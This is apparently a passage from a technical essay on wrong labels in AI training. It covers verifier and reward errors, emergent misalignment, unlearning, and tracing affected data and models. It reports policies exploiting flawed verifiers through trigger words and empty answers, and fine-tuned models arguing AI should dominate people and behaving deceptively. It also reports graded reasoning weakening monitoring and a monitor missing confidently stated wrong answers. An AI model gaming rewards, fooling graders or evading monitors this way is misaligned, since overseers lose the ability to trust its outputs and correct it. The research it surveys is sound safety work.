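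Egashira and colleagues built verifiers of this kind for their arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", the policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the verifier rewarded opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The drop in accuracy tracked the product of how much reward the trigger added and how often the policy produced it before training. A trigger that worked only half the time added too little reward, and the policy never exploited it.

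The same thing happens with verifiers that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model judge that tended to pass stock openings of a chain of reasoning. "Thought Process:" came to make up 94.26% of the policy's outputs. In another experiment, a judge passed or failed mathematics answers in ten runs that differed only in random seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed. So a developer who has trained once against a flawed judge without trouble may just have been lucky.

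Some false positives do little harm to a model's accuracy. When unit tests let wrong solutions pass because of gaps specific to particular tasks, training raised the measured reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. A developer with this kind of error has a reasonable case for leaving the model alone, but should stop using the training reward to measure progress.

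Wrong reference answers show most clearly that the harm from label errors depends on what the errors are as well as how common they are. If a reference answer is a random wrong number, the policy will almost never produce it. When every answer to a question fails, the policy learns nothing from that question, and the developer loses little more than one training question. But if the reference repeats a mistake the policy tends to make, training will reward the policy for making it.

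Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers written by a model. Performance fell steadily as the share of replaced references grew, and replacing all of them lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points. This understates the harm, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. Model-written labels are especially likely to contain such errors when the judge and the policy come from the same family, since models tend to share mistakes.

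The medical labels go through a reward model instead of a verifier, but the two quantities that Egashira and colleagues multiply are probably both large for these labels too. Leaving out the advice to see a doctor raises the score, and a policy already writes some answers without it.

### A robust loss has already absorbed the damage

Some developers prepare for wrong labels by changing the loss they minimise. This makes learning slower or less precise, and it protects against only certain kinds of error. They have to choose the loss before training, because applying a different one to the same labels later means training again.

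The simplest version assumes that errors are random and that the developer knows the flip rate *e*. Let *L*(*a*) be the usual loss when the label marks *a* as better, and *L*(*b*) the loss for the opposite label. A pair whose label favours *a* then gets the corrected loss

$$L_e(a) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(a) - e\,L(b)}{1-2e}$$

With *e* at 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss on the given label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on the true label, so it is unbiased even when nobody has identified which labels are wrong.

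It fails if the rate varies with a feature of the data. A developer that knew only the overall rate in the medical example would set *e* to 0.03, which changes the inferred medical preference from 0.42 to 0.41. The order stays reversed. With the correct local rate of 0.6, the same formula recovers the true preference:

$$\frac{0.42 - 0.6}{1 - 1.2} = 0.9$$

So a developer could in principle recover from a flip rate above one half, if it knew the rate and which pairs the rate applied to. But the precision would be poor. For close calls, 5,000 pairs with a 60% flip rate carry about as much information as 200 correctly labeled pairs.

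Developers seldom know such rates before training, and Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a loss that doesn't need them. They give each pair *i* its own adjustable error term δ<sub>*i*</sub> and add it to the difference between the rewards:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) + \delta_i\big)$$

Training adds a penalty of λ|δ<sub>*i*</sub>|, which keeps the error term at zero as long as the reward model agrees with the label by a wide enough margin, about 0.85 when λ is 0.3. Below that margin, the error term makes up the difference, so the gradient pushing a pair's two rewards apart never exceeds λ. If the reward model favors one response by 2, a label that contradicts it produces a gradient of 0.3 instead of 0.88, while a label that agrees still produces 0.12. The cap also applies to correct labels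 that contradict the reward model, which are the ones it would learn the most from.

The method beat the usual loss in 26 of 27 simulated robot-control settings and also improved DPO on dialogue and summarisation. But it could not make up for the worst errors, which the researchers created by reversing the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference in quality. At the highest rate of such errors, a simulated running robot earned 9% of the reward it would have earned with the true reward function, and the method raised this to only 21%.

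Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method learns the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. That condition fits occasional slips better than a misread guideline. If a fixed share of annotators misreads the guideline, collecting ten times as many labels produces ten times as many errors. Wrong labels that share the same error also shift the reward model towards that error, so they no longer look like outliers.

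### The harm stays within the subject of the wrong labels

If the 3,000 wrong labels affect only medical answers, the developer can restrict or filter medical use while deciding what to do. But training on errors in one area can damage others. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on a benchmark of school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after training on rewards with injected errors.

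Wrong labels can also damage a model's apparent values. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad answers. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to write insecure code. On unrelated questions, the resulting models argued that AI should dominate people, gave unsafe advice and behaved deceptively. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, and in models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards. An exploitable error in a verifier could therefore cause bad behaviour on tasks the verifier doesn't grade.

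These experiments mostly used training sets full of bad answers. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested the effect of making only some answers bad. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. For every subject except code, they tested obvious and subtle mistakes separately. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each subject.

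The paper contradicts itself on the most useful question, which is how much wrong data does harm. The results section calls the effects of 10–25% wrong data insignificant, while the conclusion says that 10% is enough for a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. The paper's curves fit the first claim better. Accuracy in finance, health and law rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. Broad misalignment became noticeable in those domains only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and it did not appear with code at any ratio.

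Another weakness is that the curves use the original GPT-4o as their endpoint for 100% correct data, not a model fine-tuned on correct answers. A gap between that endpoint and a model trained on 90% correct data could come from the wrong answers or from the fine-tuning itself. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* therefore provides modest evidence that a minority of wrong demonstrations rarely causes broad misalignment, but no evidence for a safe threshold.

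How wrong the answers are may matter as much as how many there are. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false answers with no harmful content, about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. One model wrote wrong answers and rewrote them up to three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels, from slips in a mostly correct solution to nonsense. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and asked each resulting model unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment.

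After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to those questions were misaligned. After training on the worst errors, more than 60% were, although the model's general abilities hardly changed. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the original model's disbelief in the training answers. After training, the model gave wrong answers when responding in its own words but still assigned a higher probability to the true answer in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this conflict between the model's stated answers and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

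A second experiment supports that explanation. The researchers took 12 facts from recent news and trained the model on a false version of each, using two kinds of text. One kind was written under instructions to assert the falsehood without admitting it was false, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The coherent text produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the model also believed the false version more after training on it. The two kinds of text also differed in wording, so belief may not be the only cause.

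If the explanation is right, an annotator's subtle mistake is less dangerous than a blatant one, at least outside its own subject, which would make it safer to leave ordinary slips in place. The warfarin labels are more worrying, because a capable model has probably already learned that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, and these labels reward answers that contradict this. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used sets of demonstrations in which every answer was wrong, and nobody has shown that a few per cent of wrong preference pairs has the same effect.

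Screening the data for harmful content would not be enough to show whether wrong labels can be left alone. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any set of the false news facts, and a model judge flagged at most 1.2%. The same two tools flagged between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Serious harm would have shown up in tests

If a developer has tested the released model and found nothing wrong, how much that proves depends on the test.

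Suppose the developer runs a general test of 1,000 prompts, 50 of them medical, and the wrong labels have raised the rate of harmful medical answers from 2% to 8%. That rate has quadrupled, but the test will show only about three more failures, which raises the overall failure rate by 0.3 percentage points. If the model fails 10% of the prompts overall, chance alone can move the result by about 2 points in either direction, so the test could easily miss the change.

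A test that shares the errors of the training data is worse than an insensitive one, because it can give the wrong model a higher score. Suppose the developer checks the reward model on preference pairs held out from training. The same annotators labeled them, so 60% of the medical labels are wrong there too. A reward model with every preference right agrees with 97% of the held-out labels. One with every medical preference backwards and the rest right agrees with 98%, so the developer would choose it.

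Rare wrong labels can also produce misalignment that general tests miss. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers diluted bad training data with good data. General evaluations then missed the resulting misalignment, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the bad examples. The warfarin model could therefore do well on general ethics questions and still be misaligned on questions about warfarin.

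Monitoring the training run helps, but it can miss some exploitation of wrong labels. In a 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested its monitor for reinforcement learning on realistic examples of models exploiting their rewards. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. It did not reliably detect a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it, which is one way a policy exploits a wrong label.

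In the same assessment, Anthropic said a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to reward code, so the reasoning was accidentally graded in about 8% of training episodes. The company did not know how much this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought some effect was plausible. By August it had revised the figure to at least 5.1%, and new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%, according to Webull.

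Anthropic also changed its view of the harm between April and August. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded in its August report that the error had substantially reduced how well people could monitor Claude Mythos Preview through its reasoning. Results on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether models can carry out hidden tasks without detection, supported this conclusion. The model and its training history were the same in both months, so a developer that had treated the lack of a clear finding in April as proof of no effect would have been wrong.

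Even a visible effect can be hard to trace to its cause. In the Redwood Research post on the incident, one author guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because of other features of their training. A small share of affected episodes is also weak evidence of a small effect. According to the same post, an earlier accident involved fewer than 0.01% of samples but could still have affected behaviour because it occurred near the end of training.

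### When leaving the labels alone is reasonable

Suppose the developer's 3,000 errors had been misclicks scattered at random over all 100,000 pairs. Every subject would then have a flip rate near 3%. The reward model would need about 13% more labels to be as precise on close calls as one trained on clean labels, but it would not learn to reward features of an answer that don't deserve it. Retraining to fix this would be hard to justify, but leaving the released model unchanged would be reckless if the same number of errors were concentrated in medicine.

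A developer needs error rates for separate groups of labels to tell which situation it is in, and measuring them takes fairly little work. It could divide the 100,000 pairs into 40 groups by subject and check 50 labels in each, for a total of 2,000 checks. A group with a 60% error rate would produce about 30 wrong labels in its sample, while one with a 3% rate would produce one or two. For a verifier, the developer would check answers from late in training as well as from the start, since an exploitable error may be rare at first but appear in every answer by the end.

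The hard part is choosing the groups. Dividing the pairs by subject exposes the medical errors, but dividing them by annotator, length or date might not. If the errors correlate with a feature nobody checked, every group can have a low error rate while the policy still learns that feature. Comparing the policy's answers before and after training can reveal some of these cases. For example, if far fewer answers mentioned a doctor after training, that would be a reason to recheck the labels, even if the average reward had risen and the policy had passed every general test.

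## What it means to remove a label's influence

Before repairing the model in the medical example, the developer has to decide what the repaired model should be like. One option is the model that training would have produced without the 3,000 wrong labels. Another is the model it would have produced with those labels reversed. A third is a model that never learned, from any data, to mark down medical referrals. These models can behave differently, so a method that produces one may not produce another.

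Papers on machine unlearning often leave the target unclear. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two problems. Untraining brings a model to the state it would be in if the developer had never trained it on certain examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole behaviour, given only some examples of it. Most papers use "unlearning" for both, so "behaviour unlearning" is a clearer name for the second.

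Neither problem covers wrong labels that can be replaced with correct ones. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a target for this case. A corrected version of each bad example goes back into the data, and the repaired model should lose what it learned from the old version and learn from the corrected one. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) also treats replacing labels as a form of unlearning.

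In the table, *D* is the training data, *S* is the set of wrong labels the developer has found, and *S*<sub>full</sub> is the set of all examples in *D* that teach the unwanted behaviour.

| Target | Data behind the ideal model | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Untraining | *D* without *S* | The wrong labels |
| Corrected labels | *D* with right labels in place of *S* | The wrong labels and their replacements |
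| Behaviour unlearning | *D* without *S*<sub>full</sub> | Some representative examples of the behaviour |

If the developer has found every example that teaches the behaviour, *S* equals *S*<sub>full</sub>, and untraining and behaviour unlearning have the same target.

### The formal definition

Training is partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different random numbers, take the examples in a different order and end with slightly different weights. A definition of untraining therefore has to compare the spread of models that two procedures produce. Write *A*(*D*) for the random result of training on *D*, and *U* for the random result of applying an unlearning method to the trained model. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *R* of possible models,

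$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

The set *R* could contain, for example, all models that give the warfarin warning at least nine times out of ten. The inequalities require repaired models to fall into this set about as often as retrained ones do. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. If half of all retrained models are in *R*, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between 44% and 56% of repaired models must be in it. If ε and δ are both zero, repair and retraining must produce exactly the same distribution of models.

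Under this definition, the repaired model only has to be as good as the retrained one. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining because it removes only what the model learned because it trained on *S*, and leaves anything it would have learned from the other data. If models retrained without the wrong labels still omit the warning, a perfectly untrained model omits it too.

Testing the definition directly would require retraining many models, which is infeasible for a large language model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would accept a comparison of behaviour instead of weights. If retraining is infeasible, they suggest comparing against a stated substitute for the retrained model, such as the last checkpoint from before the data was used. They object to papers that skip the comparison and count a model as repaired once it stops giving certain answers. A model can pass that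 test by refusing to answer, and rephrased questions or a little further training often bring back the supposedly forgotten material.

The procedure *A* also includes the order of the training stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to one of the datasets. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics differed by more than 20% between orders. They also prove that two versions of a simple linear model trained in opposite orders diverge exponentially during unlearning. A method that uses only the examples to be removed therefore can't match retraining for both versions. The retrained model is still a well-defined target for a developer that knows the order of its own training stages, but it can't be determined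 from the wrong labels alone.

### Memorization and cross-influence

How much untraining changes a model depends on what the removed examples taught it. The memorization score of example *i*, with input *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and label *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, measures the example's effect on the model's answer to that same example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

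In a preference pair, the input is the prompt with its two answers, and the label records which answer was preferred. Suppose the warfarin pair is the only mislabeled pair in the dataset. If reward models reproduce its wrong label in 80% of runs when trained with the pair and in 5% when trained without it, the pair's score is the difference, 0.75.

Cross-influence measures the effect of example *i* on the model's answer to another example *j*:

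$$\mathrm{xinf}(i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

An isolated wrong label tends to have a high memorization score because the rest of the data point to a different answer. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". No model would predict "chair" from the other photographs, so a model can fit this one only by storing it as an exception. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on data that included false sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 they gave the true answer to nearly all of these sums (5485 in this case), although that answer never appeared in training. They memorized the false answers only later. The order was different in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), where models fitted their training data long before they learned the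 rules of arithmetic. They also memorized wrong labels faster than right ones, especially when wrong labels were rare.

Developers can't simply train models not to memorize, because some rare examples are correct and useful. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorization scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by training 2,000 models on random 70% samples of it. About 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The highly memorized examples were a mixture of mislabeled images and unusual but correct ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, explains that the score alone can't separate the two groups, but cross-influence can because, unlike a mislabeled example, a useful rare one helps the model with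 at least one new case. A developer that checked only memorization could therefore mistake a correct label about an uncommon drug interaction for an error.

The wrong medical labels, by contrast, agree with one another. If a reward model has learned from the other labels to score answers without a referral higher, it would get the warfarin pair wrong even without training on it, so that pair's memorization score is close to zero. The model has learned the error as a rule, and the 3,000 labels together have a large cross-influence on medical questions that no annotator judged.

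The effect of untraining depends on what the removed examples influenced. If they affected neither the model's answers on those examples nor its answers on others, untraining changes almost nothing. If the model had memorized them as exceptions, only its answers on those examples change. If their cross-influence was high, its answers elsewhere change too. Untraining does what the developer wants when the wrong labels are isolated slips, but when they come from a shared misreading, the result depends on how many of them the developer has found.

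### One wrong label among a thousand that agree with it

Suppose the developer retracts only the warfarin label, but advice to see a doctor was also marked down in a thousand other pairs. Nobody has questioned those labels, because the preferred answers are fluent and confident. A model retrained without the warfarin label would still learn from the other pairs and behave as before, so the released model already satisfies the definition of untraining. The developer could truthfully report that the label has no remaining influence, even though the model's answers still described ibuprofen as harmless.

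*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) works out an exact version of this case, in which any one member of a group of examples is enough to teach something. Leaving out a single member changes nothing, so every member has a value of zero. A different measure, the Shapley value, averages what an example adds over all the orders in which the data could arrive. It would give each of the 1,001 labels an equal share of the credit, which is a fairer account of responsibility but doesn't change the effect of untraining one label. Adding up individual effects is also an unreliable way to judge the group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that a standard estimate of a group's influence was usually smaller than the real effect of removing the group.

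Differential privacy adds enough noise during training that no single example has much effect on the model, so the trained model already counts as untrained on any one label. This guarantee weakens when many labels are wrong, because the standard bound multiplies ε, the limit on one label's influence, by the number of labels. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one label becomes ε = 300 for 3,000 labels, which is too weak to rule out a large combined influence.

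The developer then has to deal with wrong labels it hasn't found. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study this problem with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In one test, they swapped half the labels between two similar classes, the kind of error they say can arise when annotators misread guidelines. They found that when 1% of the data was corrupted, retraining without 80% of the bad examples was not enough to undo the harm. They conclude that retraining on the remaining data is not the right standard when those data contain the same error. In the medical example, the random check found 120 of the 3,000 wrong labels. Deleting those leaves 2,880 wrong labels among 4,880, so the error rate falls only from 60% to 59%.

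Behaviour unlearning sets the better target here, but that target is hard to define. Judging from the 120 known errors, the behaviour to remove might be leaving out referrals, playing down the risks of drugs or sounding too sure. A broad description would also cover correct labels that favour answers without a referral, such as those for a paper cut. Pretraining text contributes to the behaviour as well, since much health advice on the web doesn't mention a doctor. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours that come from a well-defined part of the data. For other behaviours, a developer has to state how the model should behave and test for that, which Yoon and colleagues regard as a different task from unlearning.

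### A reward given during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, removing a label's influence is harder than with a fixed dataset because the label affects the data used in later training. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes one answer at step 100 of a run. The reward changes the policy, so the policy writes different answers at step 101, receives different rewards and changes again. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model, which ordinary methods of data attribution (estimating which examples caused a behaviour) don't handle.

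"The same run without that label" can therefore mean two things, as Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, explains. In a replay, the developer skips the one update but trains on the same later answers and rewards as before. In an intervention, it skips the update and lets the changed policy write new answers. Let *I* be the rate at which the final policy's quality *F* changes with the weight on that one reward. Then

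$$I_{\text{intervention}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,I_{\text{replay}}\,] + \sum_{c} \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c)$$

where *c* runs over all the ways the run could have continued, *F*(*c*) is the quality of the policy at the end of each, and *Q̇*(*c*) is the rate at which its probability changes. The sum is zero for a fixed dataset, because the later data don't depend on the model.

The two readings can give opposite answers about whether the label did harm. For example, the wrongly passed answer might contain a false result but also a check by substitution. In a replay, the reward only strengthens a bad answer, so removing it looks like an improvement. In the real run, the reward also made the policy check its work more often, and later answers that included a check were right and properly rewarded. Without the mistake, the policy might never have developed the habit. Rege proves that this reversal can occur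 even in a two-round game with two choices.

The records of a run often can't show what would have happened without the label. Rege shows that in general, even knowing the result of every possible replay would not be enough. An exception is a setting in which the learner affects later data only through its own actions. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed verifier seems to qualify. The developer could then reweight the recorded run by how much more or less likely the changed policy would have been to write each later answer. In practice, these weights would vary enormously. If skipping the update changed the probability of each answer by about 1% in a random direction, the combined weight after a million answers would typically differ from 1 by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

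However, the difference between the two readings may often be small. Rege proves that it shrinks with the square of the learning rate as long as the policy does not become nearly certain of its choices. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two estimates of the effect of removing training data, one that allowed for changes in the later data and one that ignored them. On two simulated robots, the estimates predicted the measured effects about equally well, with correlations of 0.192 and 0.191 on one robot and 0.218 for both on the other. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, and correlations of about 0.2 mean that neither estimate was good. The result may not hold for a verifier flaw that a policy learns to exploit over hundreds of steps, because such a flaw has its effect by changing the later data.

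A more basic difficulty is that the wrong verdict was never part of a dataset, and in a new run the policy might not write the answer that received it. It makes more sense to ask what the run would have produced with a repaired verifier. Repairing the verifier replaces the rule behind the label, so this question belongs with the corrected-label target, and it covers every answer on which the old verifier would have made the same mistake.

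### A label inside a reward model

A wrong preference label can shift millions of a reward model's scores, none of which is in the original dataset. The definition covers this case if *A* stands for the whole training pipeline. The untrained policy is then the one produced by training a new reward model without the label and repeating reinforcement learning with that model, which Liu and colleagues describe as the straightforward approach. Untraining only the reward model does not change the released policy.

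In the ideal case, the formula for the best policy gives the size of the change. If *r* is the old reward, *r*′ is the reward from the model trained without the wrong labels, and both policies fully maximise their objective, then

$$\pi'(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\, e^{\,(r'(a) - r(a))/\beta}$$

This expression does not include the millions of scored answers, because only the change in the reward function matters. Real policies do not reach the maximum, and they depend on which answers they happened to sample, so the formula describes the target better than it describes any actual run.

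### Which target suits which label

When a label has been corrected, the natural target is the model trained on the correction. Deletion discards a comparison that the developer now knows how to mark, in an area where the annotators went wrong and the model most needs guidance. Correction also works better when the developer has found only some of the wrong labels. The medical data contain 2,000 right labels and 3,000 wrong ones. To make the right labels a majority, the developer would have to find and delete more than 1,000 wrong labels, or find and reverse just over 500.

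The argument for deleting even these labels is that a correction is another judgement, which may come from the same kind of annotator or model that made the first mistake. Corrections that are right only 60% of the time add little information on close calls, and if they share a new systematic error, they can be worse than no correction. Untraining avoids this risk because the developer doesn't have to decide the right answer. It also has a definite reference model, whereas Yoon and colleagues note that a behavioural target always involves subjective choices about what to include.

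Untraining is the better fit for a retracted label with no correct replacement, but it does not always improve the model. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) trained image classifiers on data that included arbitrarily labeled pictures belonging to none of the available categories. A classifier trained on everything scored 95.11% on clean test images. One retrained without the mislabeled pictures scored 93.77% when they had made up 30% of the data and 90.98% when they had made up 60%. They suggest that the mislabeled pictures still taught useful visual features and that removing them shrank the training set. The exact gap is doubtful because the first classifier's score was identical at both rates, which is strange if twice as many good images were missing at the higher rate. A language model could have a different problem. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may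 invent answers once it loses the data that informed it, though they consider this a normal consequence of deletion, not a failure.

The definition of untraining comes from privacy law, which lets people have data about themselves deleted even when it is accurate. The whole purpose in those cases is to make the model resemble one that never used the data. A developer with wrong labels wants a model that behaves well, and has no reason to reproduce the faults of a model retrained without those labels. Comparing against the retrained model is still valuable, because it can reveal effects of the wrong labels that nobody thought to test for.

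The accidentally graded reasoning described earlier is a clear case for untraining, because no grade on that text would have been right. Correction is appropriate for the medical labels if the developer can identify all 3,000, except for pairs in which both answers are bad. If the developer has found only 120, deleting or reversing them won't change what the model learned, and it will have to either find most of the others or target the behaviour directly.

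## Tracing the affected labels and models

After a random check finds 120 of the 3,000 wrong medical labels, the developer still has to find the other 2,880 and every model trained on the wrong labels. If it kept good records, it can look them up. Otherwise, it has to use the data and the model to estimate which labels caused the fault, and that is less reliable.

### What a developer has to record

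A label's provenance is the record of where it came from and which datasets and models developers made with it. Most of this record is easy to keep during labeling but hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | What the developer can find with it |
|---|---|
| Annotator or grader, and date | Other labels from the same source |
| Version of the guideline, grading prompt or test code | Every label made under a faulty version |
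| A permanent identifier for each label | Copies of the label in filtered, merged or renamed datasets |
| Order of the training batches, and random seeds | The step at which a run first used the label |
| Saved checkpoints | The last model from before that step |
| Parent datasets and models, and what each contributed | Everything built on the label |

The batch order determines whether any checkpoint from the affected run is still usable. Suppose the developer shuffled its 100,000 pairs and trained the reward model on 64 at a time. With 3% of the labels wrong, the first batch has an 86% chance of containing at least one wrong label, so almost every checkpoint has been trained on some of them. If the medical pairs had come last, most of the run would have been free of wrong labels.

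No dataset contains the rewards from a verifier, so the developer has to log each answer with its reward, the training step and the verifier's version. At 4 kilobytes an answer, the 9.2 million scored answers from one pass through DeepSeekMath's questions would take up only about 37 gigabytes. After repairing the verifier, the developer can run it on the saved answers and count the wrong rewards at each step.

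### From the guideline to the released model

In the medical example, suppose 20 annotators each judged 250 medical pairs, and 15 of them misread the guideline. With complete records, the developer could trace the error as follows.

1. The instruction about doctors first appeared in version 3 of the guideline. Annotators judged all 5,000 medical pairs under that version, so all 5,000 are suspect.
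2. In about 200 of each annotator's pairs, exactly one answer advises seeing a doctor. Annotators who understood the instruction nearly always preferred that answer, and those who misread it nearly always preferred the other. Counting each person's choices therefore identifies the 15.
3. Those 15 people judged 3,750 pairs. In 3,000 of these, only one answer advises seeing a doctor, and these are the wrong labels.
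4. A search for the 3,000 identifiers finds them in the original dataset and in a shorter copy that another team made for a smaller model.
5. The training logs list one reward model trained on the original dataset, and one reinforcement learning run that used this reward model. The run began from the SFT checkpoint, which is the last version of the policy that the labels did not affect.
6. The released policy later wrote demonstrations for the smaller model. The reward model also had a second use, which was to pick the best of several answers for the next model's SFT data.

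The last use is the easiest to miss because the new SFT dataset contains no preference labels and no text from the released policy. However, the faulty reward model determined which medical answers went into it.

### Lineages that cross organisations

Developers build on one another's models and data, so a complete lineage usually includes work from several organisations. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) spent many hours tracing a single model by hand and still had no reasonably complete graph. They then built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that reads papers, model cards and code, and repeats the search for every upstream model or dataset it finds. Across four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies that a second model confirmed from the cited evidence. Some chains were eight steps long.

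Simpler records miss most of these links. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, records which model each one derives from, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used this information to trace the family trees of 1.86 million models. But a wrong label can spread without anyone copying a model's weights. In the widest version of their graph, Adhikesaven and colleagues confirmed 1,654 dependencies. Only 28 were cases of one model starting from another's weights, while 350 were operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it.

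In one example, Llama-3-70B rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier was trained on the ratings. That classifier selected pages for FineMath, a dataset of mathematical web text that became part of the pretraining data for the small model SmolLM3. SmolLM3's documentation doesn't name Llama as a source, so if the ratings turned out to be wrong, someone reading only that documentation would have no reason to think SmolLM3 was affected.

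Olmo 3 is much easier to trace than most models because Ai2, the institute behind it, publishes the individual preferred and rejected answers, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluation tools (Ai2, 2026). Goodfire's researchers could therefore change one component at a time and compare the result with the official checkpoints, and they traced part of a rise in harmful compliance to individual preference pairs. However, the main report omits some of the lineage. Adhikesaven and colleagues had to read file names in a training script to learn that some preference pairs came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

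A model's output may not show which earlier model it was trained from. Ettinger and colleagues started training their chat model from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so a bad demonstration meant for the reasoning model also affected the chat model. But they found no remnants of the reasoning format in the chat model's answers at the SFT stage.

ModSleuth can find only dependencies that developers have disclosed. A model whose developers publish little will seem to have few ancestors, so a short lineage isn't evidence that a retracted label never reached it.

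### Withdrawn data stays in use

A retraction also has to reach everyone who holds a copy. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. Creators often take one down without giving a reason or telling people to stop using it.

Early evidence of how problems in a dataset spread comes from datasets of faces and people, which raised concerns about privacy and ethics rather than wrong labels. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers citing three such datasets and identified derived datasets and models as one way the harm continued. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports that one of the three, DukeMTMC, appeared in more than 135 papers after its retraction, and that 116 of those used derived datasets. Most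 of these users would not have seen a notice on the original download page. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that derived datasets can also lose the warnings that came with the original.

A medical case from 2026 did involve wrong labels. Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, hosted photographs that supposedly showed people having a stroke. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis, and others showed celebrities. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), the statistician Adrian Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle removed it only after a dental journal complained that it contained the journal's copyrighted pictures. The dataset's page now shows an error with no explanation. Kaggle says it tells uploaders why it removes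 their datasets, but it did not answer a question about how it informs users.

Barnett's group had already investigated two other Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues). Nobody could establish where either dataset came from, yet ThePrint reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies had used them. Clinicians had probably used three of the resulting models, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. By July 2026 journals had retracted seven articles, according to Barnett's university (QUT, 2026). That month, researchers defended their use of the stroke dataset in a new preprint by noting that more than 100 papers had used it, a figure they took from Barnett's work on why the dataset is unreliable.

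LAION, a nonprofit that publishes lists of links to captioned web images, offers a better example of how to retract data. It withdrew its LAION-5B dataset after researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and later released a cleaned version. Anyone holding a derived dataset can compare it with the new release and delete the entries LAION removed, The Decoder reports. The same approach would work for preference labels if each had a permanent identifier, although a translated or rewritten copy could lose it. Models trained on the old data need separate action. One version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, stayed easily accessible for about eight months after the withdrawal, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

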